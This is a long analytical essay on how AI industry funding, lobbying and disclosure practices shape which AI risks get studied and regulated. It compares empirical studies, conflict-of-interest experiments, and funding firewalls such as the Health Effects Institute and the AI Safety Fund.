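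Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments the articles reported in defence of such conduct. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. The researchers grouped the arguments into 11 kinds, none of which was a warning of catastrophe. That supports the deregulation account. It counts only slightly against the diversion account, because the annotators were looking for justifications of industry influence and might not have recorded a warning about extinction as one.

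The sample favoured this result in some ways. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool that experts had deliberately filled with stories about capture and regulation. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those 25, compared with 3% of the other 75. The 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three AI summits, chosen partly for words such as "regulation" and "antitrust" in their titles, so arguments about regulation were bound to be common in the sample.

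Even without the 25 selected articles, "regulation stifles innovation" was the most common argument. It appeared in 13% of the Reuters articles (about ten), while the red tape argument appeared in 11% (about eight). In the 25 selected articles, red tape was more common, by seven articles to six. The exact ranking therefore depends on a few articles, but the finding that both arguments recur is more secure.

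The figure of 249 is less reliable. Two trained annotators labelled each article separately, and before discussing it they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44. Exact agreement is hard to reach when an article can have several labels, but for the remaining 35 they had no labels in common. They later settled their differences together, but a different team could easily arrive at a different total.

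The total also covers very different kinds of behaviour. It includes companies ignoring copyright law as instances of capture, although breaking a law isn't the same as influencing one. The arguments don't always come from companies, either. In eight articles, the appeal to competitiveness appeared alongside a government's adoption of the industry's description of the issue. Birhane and colleagues state that they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

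Policy experts also worry more about weak regulation than about the wrong risks getting priority. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024. But the interviewer had shown the experts a table of ways industry exerts influence and asked which mattered most, so they didn't all think of it unprompted.

Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about rules that were too weak, or none at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that burden the businesses using a model but not its developer. Only three discussed the popular theory that large AI companies want strict rules to shut out competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

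The industry arguments they described closely resembled those in the news articles. Companies told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI arms race, that safety conflicts with innovation, or that rules would hurt freely shared software. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generation means that policing, surveillance and military uses are ignored. This kind of diversion moves attention from one set of current uses to another, rather than from the present to a future catastrophe.

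Wei and colleagues excluded people working for developers of general-purpose AI and did not choose their experts at random. Even in this group, most didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviews show what informed outsiders feared at the time. They can help in choosing between the accounts, but they don't measure how far companies had succeeded.

Companies can also use safety research as an argument against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on Tim Wu's 2003 account of how programmers used software to reduce the burden of obeying the law. File-sharing networks, for example, made copyright harder to enforce. The paper argues that AI companies now use technology to influence future laws as well as to avoid existing ones.

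Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. A company promises to add certain safeguards if a test shows a certain ability. The company chooses the test, the threshold and the safeguards, and can then cite this arrangement as a reason to let it regulate itself. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI advised the US government to concentrate on helping the same science mature.

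If the tests are too immature to put into law, they are also a weak basis for a company's own promises. A company could reply that it can revise its policy in a month, while a legislature might take years to correct a bad law. That is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but not for letting the company revise them.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere, and their study of public statements can't show whether lawmakers were persuaded. In one of their cases, the law moved towards what Google had requested, though Google may not have been the reason. The company asked the European Union in 2021 to keep open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk uses.

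Yew and Judge also cite Rodrigo Ochigame's earlier argument that, as talk of regulation grew around 2018, companies promoted voluntary principles and technical fixes for bias and unfairness. If Ochigame is right, companies used a present harm then much as Yew and Judge say they use catastrophic risks now. In both accounts, the remedy leaves companies in charge of their own conduct.

### Academic incentives to criticise AI

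Academics have their own reasons to prefer some topics over others. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* cites Peter Königs in arguing that professional incentives reward philosophers for criticising AI. Journals are more likely to accept articles that criticise AI, and funders tend to give grants to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs more research. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike chatbots, which have made their jobs harder and may reduce their status.

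The essay's main example of a funder with too much influence is the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. According to the essay, Mellon has a virtual monopoly on humanities funding, and some academics have reported changing their research to suit the foundation. The author is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the industry, and discloses a grant supported by the John Templeton Foundation.

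University research may not be neutral either. If universities study bias more than companies do, companies may be neglecting the subject, but academics may also be writing about it because it gets them published. Strauss and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows what share of papers ought to be about bias. The Omidyar Network helped pay for their study, and Birhane's laboratory is supported by a programme of the related Omidyar Group, so funders' preferences could also affect who gets to study companies' influence.

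The essay doesn't measure how strong these pressures are. One way to measure them would be to follow academics before and after they get a permanent post. If career incentives produce the criticism, it should soften once they need publications less.

Opposing incentives can still leave the field unbalanced. If companies reward work on alignment and journals reward work on bias, both subjects could grow while nobody studies how companies filter content after release.

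### Separating funding from research and publicity

A company influences which AI risks get priority through its own research, its public arguments and its payments to outsiders. Ending its grants would not stop its research or lobbying, so it matters which of these channels each study examined.

| Study | What it examined | Which account it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Companies' own papers | Mainly pre-release, though universities show a similar neglect; the shift away from bias also fits diversion |
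| Delaney and colleagues | Companies' own papers on large-scale risks | None directly, because the study left out present harms and systems in use |
| Birhane and colleagues | News reports about companies and governments | Deregulation |
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' views of industry influence | Deregulation |
| Yew and Judge | Companies' technologies and policy statements | Deregulation, with tests before release as one of the means |
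| Hoes and Gilardi | The public's response to warnings | None; it counts against diversion of the public |

None of these studies compares the risks that outsiders study when they have company money with the risks they study without it. Wei and colleagues come closest, because some of their experts discussed influence on academia. A former congressional staffer said that companies can support people whose sincere views already suit the companies' interests, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This describes industrial selection, but it is one person's account, with no measurement.

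Researchers could fill this gap with the kind of data Strauss and colleagues collected. They would compare the topics of university papers that acknowledge company money with the topics of those that don't. Suppose one university paper in ten had company funding, and 4% of those papers dealt with high-risk uses, compared with 6% of the rest. A study would need about 11,000 university papers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Strauss and colleagues had about 6,900, so researchers would need to add more universities or years. They would also need each author's earlier papers to see whether the topics changed after the funding began.

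To test the deregulation account, readers who don't know who paid for a paper would need to record its proposed remedy as well as its risk. One paper on chatbots and viruses might recommend a government licence, and another voluntary testing by the developer. A count of topics would put them in the same category, although a company that opposes regulation would much prefer to fund the second. If company-funded papers covered the same risks as other papers but recommended binding rules half as often, the money would be associated with a different view of regulation but not with a difference in which risks got attention.

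## Disclosure: how complete it is and how people respond

Comparing papers that acknowledge company money with papers that don't only works if authors report the money. Disclosure, a public statement of who paid for the work and of its authors' other financial ties, is also the most common response to a conflict of interest. It can fail because authors leave things out or because readers don't know how much to adjust for what is disclosed.

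### Missing declarations

*Smoke and mirrors?* (McDonald, McCausland and colleagues, 2023) checked 553 publications from 2010 to 2021 by ten authors with tobacco industry funding. It compiled a profile of each author's ties from a University of Bath website, LinkedIn and the author's own papers, then compared it with what each publication declared. Only 183 (33%) had a complete declaration of ties from the previous three years. Another 282 (51%) had an incomplete one, and 88 (16%) had none. Some authors listed several ties in one paper and declared no conflict in another.

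McDonald and colleagues asked experts in tobacco control to name authors who might be reporting their ties badly, then picked the ten named most often, so the 33% isn't a rate for tobacco research as a whole. The study is more useful for showing how ties go undisclosed. Six of the ten had received tobacco money only indirectly, through a foundation whose sole funder was Philip Morris International. An author can truthfully name such a foundation without most readers realising that a tobacco company funds it. An AI safety researcher who thanks a foundation without mentioning its shares in AI companies leaves out similar information, although a donor who owns shares is more independent than a foundation that relies on one company for its money.

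Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied papers on social media, a field closer to AI, and did not select authors for poor disclosure. About half of the papers they checked had a company tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period, but only 20% gave any sign of one, even counting authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

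Editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties.

Some of these authors may have thought they had nothing to declare. The study counts past collaboration with a company's employees as a tie, and it counts Microsoft money as relevant to a paper about Twitter. A narrower definition would give a lower figure. But the search also missed many ties because it relied on public records. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, those records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor.

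Machine learning had even less disclosure in the recent past. Hagendorff and Meding found three explicit conflict-of-interest statements in more than 10,000 conference papers from 2015 to 2019, although many university authors thanked a company.

### Company roles missing from a policy proposal

In September 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It argued that evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to strong measures. It disclosed only the researchers' universities and research institutes.

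Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, pointed out that five of the 17 also had roles at companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl) and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale). In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", without naming them or the companies.

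The group doesn't appear to have answered the criticism directly. But in July 2025, all 17 authors and three new co-authors published a longer version of their argument that listed their outside roles, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks. It also listed a part-time job at Meta for Sanjeev Arora, whom Casper and colleagues hadn't named, perhaps because the job was more recent.

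Casper and colleagues called the ties "conveniently hidden", which is a little unfair, since AI researchers would have known about some of them. Legislators, for whom the proposal was meant, were less likely to know. The omission doesn't show that companies influenced the text. Twelve of the proposal's authors weren't on Casper and colleagues' list, and the proposal included a registry of capable models, which companies might not welcome. But a legislator deciding how much evidence to demand before regulating Meta would reasonably want to know that a Meta vice president had helped write the proposal.

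The ties matter more for the proposed remedy than for the choice of risks. The proposal called for research on everything from discrimination to extreme risks, so it didn't favour either side of the dispute over priorities. A high standard of evidence could delay binding rules on all of these risks.

### Rules for papers, think tanks and testimony

Authors must declare ties from the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A researcher whose Google grant ended three and a half years ago would have to declare it at *PNAS* and *Science* but not at *Nature*. Five of the eight experts who answered McDonald and colleagues' survey thought three years was too short, partly because a paper can take so long to write and publish.

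Since 2020, NeurIPS has asked authors to declare both a paper's funding and their related financial interests outside it. This is a clear improvement on the years that Hagendorff and Meding studied, but the experience of journals shows that a rule doesn't guarantee complete answers.

Think tanks have more freedom over what they disclose, because American charities that rely on broad public support don't have to name their donors publicly. The US House of Representatives has required non-government witnesses at its hearings to declare related federal grants since 1997 and payments from foreign governments since 2015. Since 2021 they have also had to say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. A professor with a large research grant from an American AI company could follow these rules without mentioning the grant. The Senate has no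 equivalent rule covering all its committees.

The main proposal from 2026 is for journals to audit all the social media research they have published and correct papers that broke their rules. It comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). He and his colleagues also suggest that independent authors replace the usual "no competing interests" with a specific statement, harder to sign without thinking, that they have not been funded or employed by any social media company, or collaborated with one.

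McDonald and colleagues support a public register in which researchers would enter their ties once, in a record that every journal could use. They also cite a much simpler change by a German journal, which replaced an open question about conflicts with yes-or-no questions. Twice as many authors then declared a conflict.

### Advice after a disclosure

Even complete disclosure can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, which Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators and had the estimators guess the value of the coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value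 for an estimator to read.

Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Half of the conflicted groups' advice sheets disclosed this in large bold type, directly below the suggested value. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gained from accuracy | Adviser gained from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gained from high guesses, disclosed |
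|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 but widened the gap between advice and guess by only $2.47. Estimators distrusted the advice more, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Students tended to undervalue the coins even when nobody had a reason to mislead them. The inflated advice happened to offset this, so the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, though individual guesses were further off.

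Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, or because they expect the listener to discount their advice. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. It provides strong evidence that disclosure made the advice worse, but the fall in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

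A second experiment gave people more information. It paired 261 participants to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, kept each pair together for all four rounds and had advisers write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. A later replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the estimators' guesses. When the original and replication were combined, estimators still earned less with disclosure.

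Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, particularly when listeners can learn the truth afterwards or punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, and many gave advice outside it, whereas real advisers often believe their own biased advice. In another, the experimenters' system punished every bad adviser that a listener chose to penalise.

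Cain is defending his own results here, but the objection fits AI well. If a company-funded researcher says a chatbot treats older job applicants fairly, another team can rerun the test next month. But nobody can check a 1% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in time to damage the researcher's reputation. The conditions that make disclosure work are therefore more common for present harms than for catastrophic risks.

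Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while making them feel more obliged to follow it. People may worry that refusing will look like an accusation. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases if people can decide out of the adviser's sight. A legislator who reads a funded paper alone can ignore it, but may find it harder to reject advice from someone at a roundtable who has just disclosed company funding.

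Sometimes disclosure makes little difference. Maderer (2019), writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports a study in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest didn't change their recommendations or ratings of the research. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with real patients. It found that letters about doctors' industry ties taught patients about the ties, but concluded that disclosure was not a complete solution if the aim was for patients to allow for bias when making decisions.

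The best argument for disclosure may be that it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest in the first place. In experiments where advisers could turn down a conflict, more of them did so when they would have to disclose it. A think tank might likewise turn down a company grant that it would be embarrassed to list.

### Making payments to doctors public

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the US government publishes the records. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research which found that the law had little effect on average payments, but that companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. It also cites research on states whose own laws required public disclosure, which found that payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more.

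Massachusetts also had a disclosure law, and prescriptions there fell for both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Drug companies mostly promote their branded drugs, so if disclosure had only weakened the companies' influence, some patients should have switched to generics. Doctors may instead have become more cautious about prescribing these drugs at all.

The payments evidence suggests that an average could hide the effect of a similar law for AI. Suppose a company gives 100 researchers $1,000 each, and after the law it gives ten of them $10,000 each and the other 90 nothing. The average across the 100 is still $1,000. Far fewer researchers have a conflict of interest, but those ten depend on the company much more. Social media companies' support was already concentrated in this way without such a law.

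Public records of payments also help researchers, whether or not patients use them. The study of insulin prescriptions could compare paid and unpaid doctors because the payments were on record. Nobody can look up AI companies' payments to professors in the same way, so researchers have had to search CVs and acknowledgements.

### A model disclosure

Bak-Coleman and colleagues set a good example in their own paper by declaring conference accommodation from Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, and a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that one of them had worked on without being paid from it. They also disclosed that two of them belong to a research centre with funding and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they studied.

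An AI safety paper needs to disclose more, because model access and the shares a funder owns can matter as much as a grant. This example is for an invented study of whether a chatbot helps people make viruses. Northgate is the chatbot's developer, and the Larch Foundation is a private donor.

> The Larch Foundation gave us $300,000 for this study, three-quarters of its cash cost. Our university paid the rest. Northgate, which makes the chatbot we tested, gave us credits with a list price of $50,000. It also let us use the model for six weeks before release, and could have ended that access at any time. Northgate read a draft and asked for two changes. We corrected a factual error and refused to remove a result. In the past five years, Northgate paid one of us (B.O.) $12,000 for consulting. Another (C.L.) owns Northgate shares worth $50,000 to $100,000. We have no other ties to AI companies,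 apart from shares held through pension and index funds. Northgate shares made up 40% of the Larch Foundation's assets in December 2025. The foundation had no say over our methods or conclusions. We asked the foundation to fund two studies, this one and a test of whether the chatbot marks down older job applicants. It funded only this one, and we have not done the other.

The amounts let readers tell a major dependence from a minor one. The date of the foundation's holdings also matters, because a stake in an AI company can grow several times over while researchers are writing the paper.

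Authors sometimes can't complete such a statement. A foundation may not tell them what it owns, and a donor-advised fund may not tell them whose money it is passing on. They should say that they asked and didn't get an answer, which is more useful than naming the funder and leaving readers to assume it has no industry ties.

### Questions that nobody asked

Disclosure is useful for the virus study because readers have a result to check. Knowing about Northgate's credits and the authors' shares gives them a reason to check the methods. They might notice that the test used too few volunteers, or that the authors described a weak result too favorably.

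Disclosure helps much less with agenda-setting. The unfunded study of older applicants has no paper, so it has no disclosure statement. The last paragraph of the model statement mentions one missing study, but only because the researchers proposed it to the foundation. If they had expected a refusal and never asked, they could have signed an honest statement that didn't mention the study.

Disclosures gathered from a whole field can reveal patterns that no single author could disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues gathered the company ties for every paper and found that they were more common in some subjects than in others. But their data cover only published research, and the researchers had to find many of the ties themselves.

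Funders could fill part of the gap by publishing how many proposals they receive and fund on each subject, but that wouldn't pay for the missing work. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Graham (2025) calls for more research on whether measures other than disclosure work.

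## Firewalls, pooled funds and refusing the money

Disclosure tells readers who paid but leaves the payer's power unchanged. A firewall reduces that power, because it is a rule or body that keeps the payer away from choosing questions, recipients, results and renewals. Few arrangements do all of this, and people often call a programme independent when it does only one part. Five questions help to show which part:

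1. Who chooses the topic?
2. Who chooses the recipients?
3. Who controls the data, or access to the product under study?
4. Who can delay publication?
5. Who decides whether the funding continues?

The last question is easy to overlook. Even researchers with complete freedom under a three-year grant will wonder, in the third year, what the company would like to see in the next application.

### The Health Effects Institute

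The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, grew out of a 1977 requirement in the US Clean Air Act that vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, which led to what HEI's president called "dueling, defensive science" (Greenbaum, 2022, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up HEI jointly, and it opened in 1980. The EPA has typically paid half of its costs, and vehicle and engine makers have paid the other half.

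Both sides have to agree on HEI's board. The board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. One selects studies through open competition, and the other reviews the results. HEI publishes every result with the reviewers' commentary and takes no position on policy.

Its best-known test began with a Harvard study of 8,111 adults in six American cities, which found in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, of 552,138 adults, used American Cancer Society data and found a 17% difference. The EPA relied on both in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles in the air. Opponents demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. Protesters in Washington handed out fliers accusing the university of hiding "secret" data, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*.

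Harvard and the cancer society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. An expert panel held a competition and picked a group led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. A separate panel reviewed the work. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports that the team checked a sample of the original records and got almost the same results, 28% and 18%.

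The team then analysed the data in many other ways. The link between pollution and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team allowed for the similarity of neighbouring cities or included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The reviewers also warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

HEI got half its money from vehicle and engine makers, yet it upheld the evidence for stricter limits on pollution. That is a good record, but it doesn't prove that the firewall made the difference. The original data were sound, so an honest team without a firewall might have found the same thing. HEI's other sponsor, the EPA, wanted the studies to hold up because its new limits depended on them. The sponsors' opposing interests may have protected HEI as much as the committees did, since if either had pressured the institute, the other would have had a reason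 to object.

HEI's choice of topics is less protected from sponsors than its results are. The 2000 report claimed "complete autonomy" in setting priorities, but Greenbaum described sponsors' input into priorities as part of the design. HEI writes a new research plan every five years in consultation with its sponsors, who renew its funding on the same schedule. A public fight had already raised the question behind the reanalysis, so HEI did not have to think of it.

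The government's half of the funding has also become less secure. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Its award for 2025 to 2030 is $15 million, 40% less even before inflation. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the new grant's goals as clean air, "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. These look like headings for the whole agency and may not affect which studies HEI picks. But if the government and the car makers come to want the same answers, splitting the funding equally between them will no longer balance one interest against the other.

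### The alcohol trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was also an intermediary between companies and researchers when it ran a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. The trial would have compared people who had one drink a day with people who had none, to see whether alcohol protects the heart. Five alcohol producers, including Diageo and Heineken, agreed to pay about two-thirds of the cost. Their money went through a private foundation that supports NIH, so the companies weren't formally paying the researchers.

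The contacts that mattered had come years earlier, when two researchers approached Diageo in 2013 and officials at NIH's alcohol institute, the NIAAA, joined them in courting the industry. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) describe these contacts in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, using emails from 2013 to 2015 that NIH later released. The scientists told executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe" (quoted in Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*).

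The companies discussed almost every part of the design. They asked whether the trial would count breast cancer as an outcome, whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease, and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One executive asked whether to narrow the age range. The emails don't establish that any particular suggestion changed the trial. However, officials accepted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so the researchers had to offer a design that the companies would like.

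After press reports about these contacts, NIH ordered a review. The reviewers found that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main outcome also left out heart failure, so the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". The reviewers also found that officials had in effect steered the grant to Kenneth Mukamal, who led the trial. The researchers stood by their work, but NIH ended the trial in June 2018, after it had enrolled 105 people and spent $4 million of public money.

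Company executives had wanted reassurance from the start that the NIAAA would play a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. A public agency's involvement can therefore make research funding more valuable to the company that provides it. The same could happen in AI if a government institute lends its name to research that companies helped to design.

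The industry may also have influenced other research. An NIAAA official wrote that a spirits industry executive had pressed the official "again" about a grant to study how privatising alcohol sales affects drinking. The reviewers noticed that the NIAAA had cut some kinds of policy research, but considered such changes normal. Mitchell and colleagues want further investigation, which seems reasonable because the emails show that the industry had opinions about the agency's other grants but don't show that it changed the agency's decisions.

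### Meta's election studies

Meta did not pay the outside academics who worked with its staff on studies of the 2020 US election. The studies tested how Facebook and Instagram affected voters, and the academics had control of the papers. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academics, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from Facebook was "crucial to our independence". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also said that the academics had full independence and didn't answer to the company.

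Meta still had to approve the experiments. The academic leaders could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier data-sharing project with the company. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the whole process, found the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for others.

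In practice, Meta usually gave its permission. Several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that the company provided nearly all the data they asked for and didn't try to influence the research. The first papers appeared in July 2023, two years later than planned, a delay the lead researchers put down to sorting and analysing the data.

The bigger problem was that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the studies were running, without making them public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution. The measures reduced harmful content on the platforms, and the journals' reviewers didn't know about them. Meta had good reasons to act against such content around an election, so the measures may have had nothing to do with the studies. Even so, an experiment that compared the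 normal feed with an alternative would have tested a normal feed with less harmful content than usual.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed with that interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

If an outside group spends two weeks testing a chatbot on its developer's servers, the developer could add a filter on the second day, for good reasons, and the testers might never know. A contract could require the developer to log every change to the model and its filters during the test and to let the testers publish the log.

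### Bans on tobacco money

Some institutions refuse an industry's money altogether. Several public health schools don't accept tobacco grants. The journal *PLoS Medicine* stopped considering research funded by tobacco companies in 2010, and the *BMJ* did the same in 2013. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The treaty's guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation makes it necessary, and to do so openly. A similar rule for alcohol would have barred NIAAA staff from courting Diageo.

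McDonald and colleagues' study of disclosure showed that journals' bans on tobacco company grants have not kept scientists with tobacco money out of the research literature. Most of the ten scientists in the study had received the money only through a foundation, which such bans could easily miss. The effect of Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty is harder to isolate, because countries that follow it often also tax tobacco and restrict its advertising.

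A ban can still usefully deny a company the prestige of a leading journal or university, but it does little to protect the choice of topic unless someone else funds the work the company would have avoided.

AI researchers would also lose more from a complete ban, because some of their work needs a developer's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize technology companies but still reject an absolute firewall, arguing that collaboration can give academics data they couldn't get otherwise.

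### Pooled funds for AI safety

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn. The founders decided that it would mainly support ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included independent experts. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the companies' own Forum took over the fund. Whether or not anyone planned it, the fund lost its main firewall, which was the outside administrator.

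The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's latest awards, which total a little over $5 million for 11 groups, or about $460,000 each. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals. It had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (such as deepfakes) in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. Most of the winning titles concern biological threats, cyberattacks or the oversight of agents. None mentions synthetic content, the subject closest to present harms. The proposals on it may have been weak, and publishing the number received on each subject would help to settle that.

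At least two of the fund's 11 projects study groups of AI systems that interact with each other, a subject missing from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted. This suggests that the fund doesn't only reflect its members' interests. It can fill gaps in companies' research, at least where the findings wouldn't obviously hurt those companies. The fund now plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that remove "urgent bottlenecks", which gives the Forum more say over topics than an open call would.

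The UK-led Alignment Project has a stronger firewall, because a government body leads it and OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the money. Losing OpenAI's money would hurt the fund but not close it. However, the fund was limited to alignment before anyone applied, so fair judging does little to help a team that wants to study discrimination by hiring software.

Partnerships with public science agencies have the same limit. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems. NSF's expert reviewers judge the proposals, which protects the choice of recipients from the partner's influence. Amazon had earlier joined NSF in a programme of the same size on fairness. Such partnerships can support research on both catastrophic and present harms, but each subject needs a rich partner, and AI companies are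 unlikely to fund research on their own market power.

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both back an institute for youth AI safety, which works on a present harm. Rival backers could be useful because each company would have a reason to complain if the institute's tests favored the other's chatbot. But rivals often share an interest in leaving some questions unstudied. For example, both companies could lose customers if research showed that children under a certain age shouldn't use chatbots at all. HEI's sponsors disagreed about whether pollution was harmful, a deeper conflict than one between two companies selling similar products.

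### Recipients that turn money down

Recipients can build a firewall of their own by refusing some donors. Transformer compared the rules of several AI nonprofits:

- METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that in practice it is usually much stricter than this.
- The Tarbell Center refuses companies that develop the most advanced AI, and also refuses personal gifts from their employees.
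- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI, which all work on catastrophic risks, had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees. FAR.AI is also one of the AI Safety Fund's new grantees.

The AI Now Institute, which concentrates on companies' power and present harms, refuses corporate money but accepts grants from foundations.

METR's rule is the best targeted, because it covers the individuals whose decisions METR may have to criticise. It protects METR's funding but not its access to models. Tarbell's rule would stop an Anthropic engineer from giving $500, yet Tarbell accepts money from Coefficient Giving, despite that funder's link to Anthropic shares. Rules about companies and their employees don't cover such ties. A foundation could be asked to state what share of its assets is in AI companies, and a recipient could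 set a limit on that share.

Refusing money can severely limit what a group in a small field can do. Suppose a group that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, with $2 million from AI companies, $6 million from a foundation that owns AI shares and $2 million from other donors. If it gives up the company money, it can probably keep most of its staff. If it also gives up the foundation's money, it will have a fifth of its budget left and may not be able to test anything difficult. If so, the companies would face less scrutiny, which would defeat the purpose of refusing the money.

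It would make sense for a group's donation rule to depend on its work. A group that judges whether a company's model is safe enough to release should be strict, because people have to trust the verdict. A group that builds free software for finding faults in models can accept more money, since anyone can check whether the software works. Both groups could still be drawn towards topics that donors like, which a donation rule alone can't prevent.

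### Protecting the choice of topic

The table puts the five questions to the four best-documented arrangements.

| Question | Health Effects Institute | Alcohol trial | Meta's election studies | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic? | HEI, after consulting its sponsors | Researchers and officials, with a design meant to attract companies | Academics and Meta, which approved the experiments | The founding companies at first, now the Forum |
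| Who chooses the recipients? | A committee the sponsors don't appoint | Officials, who steered the grant to one researcher | Two academic leaders with ties to Meta | Meridian at first, the Forum since 2025 |
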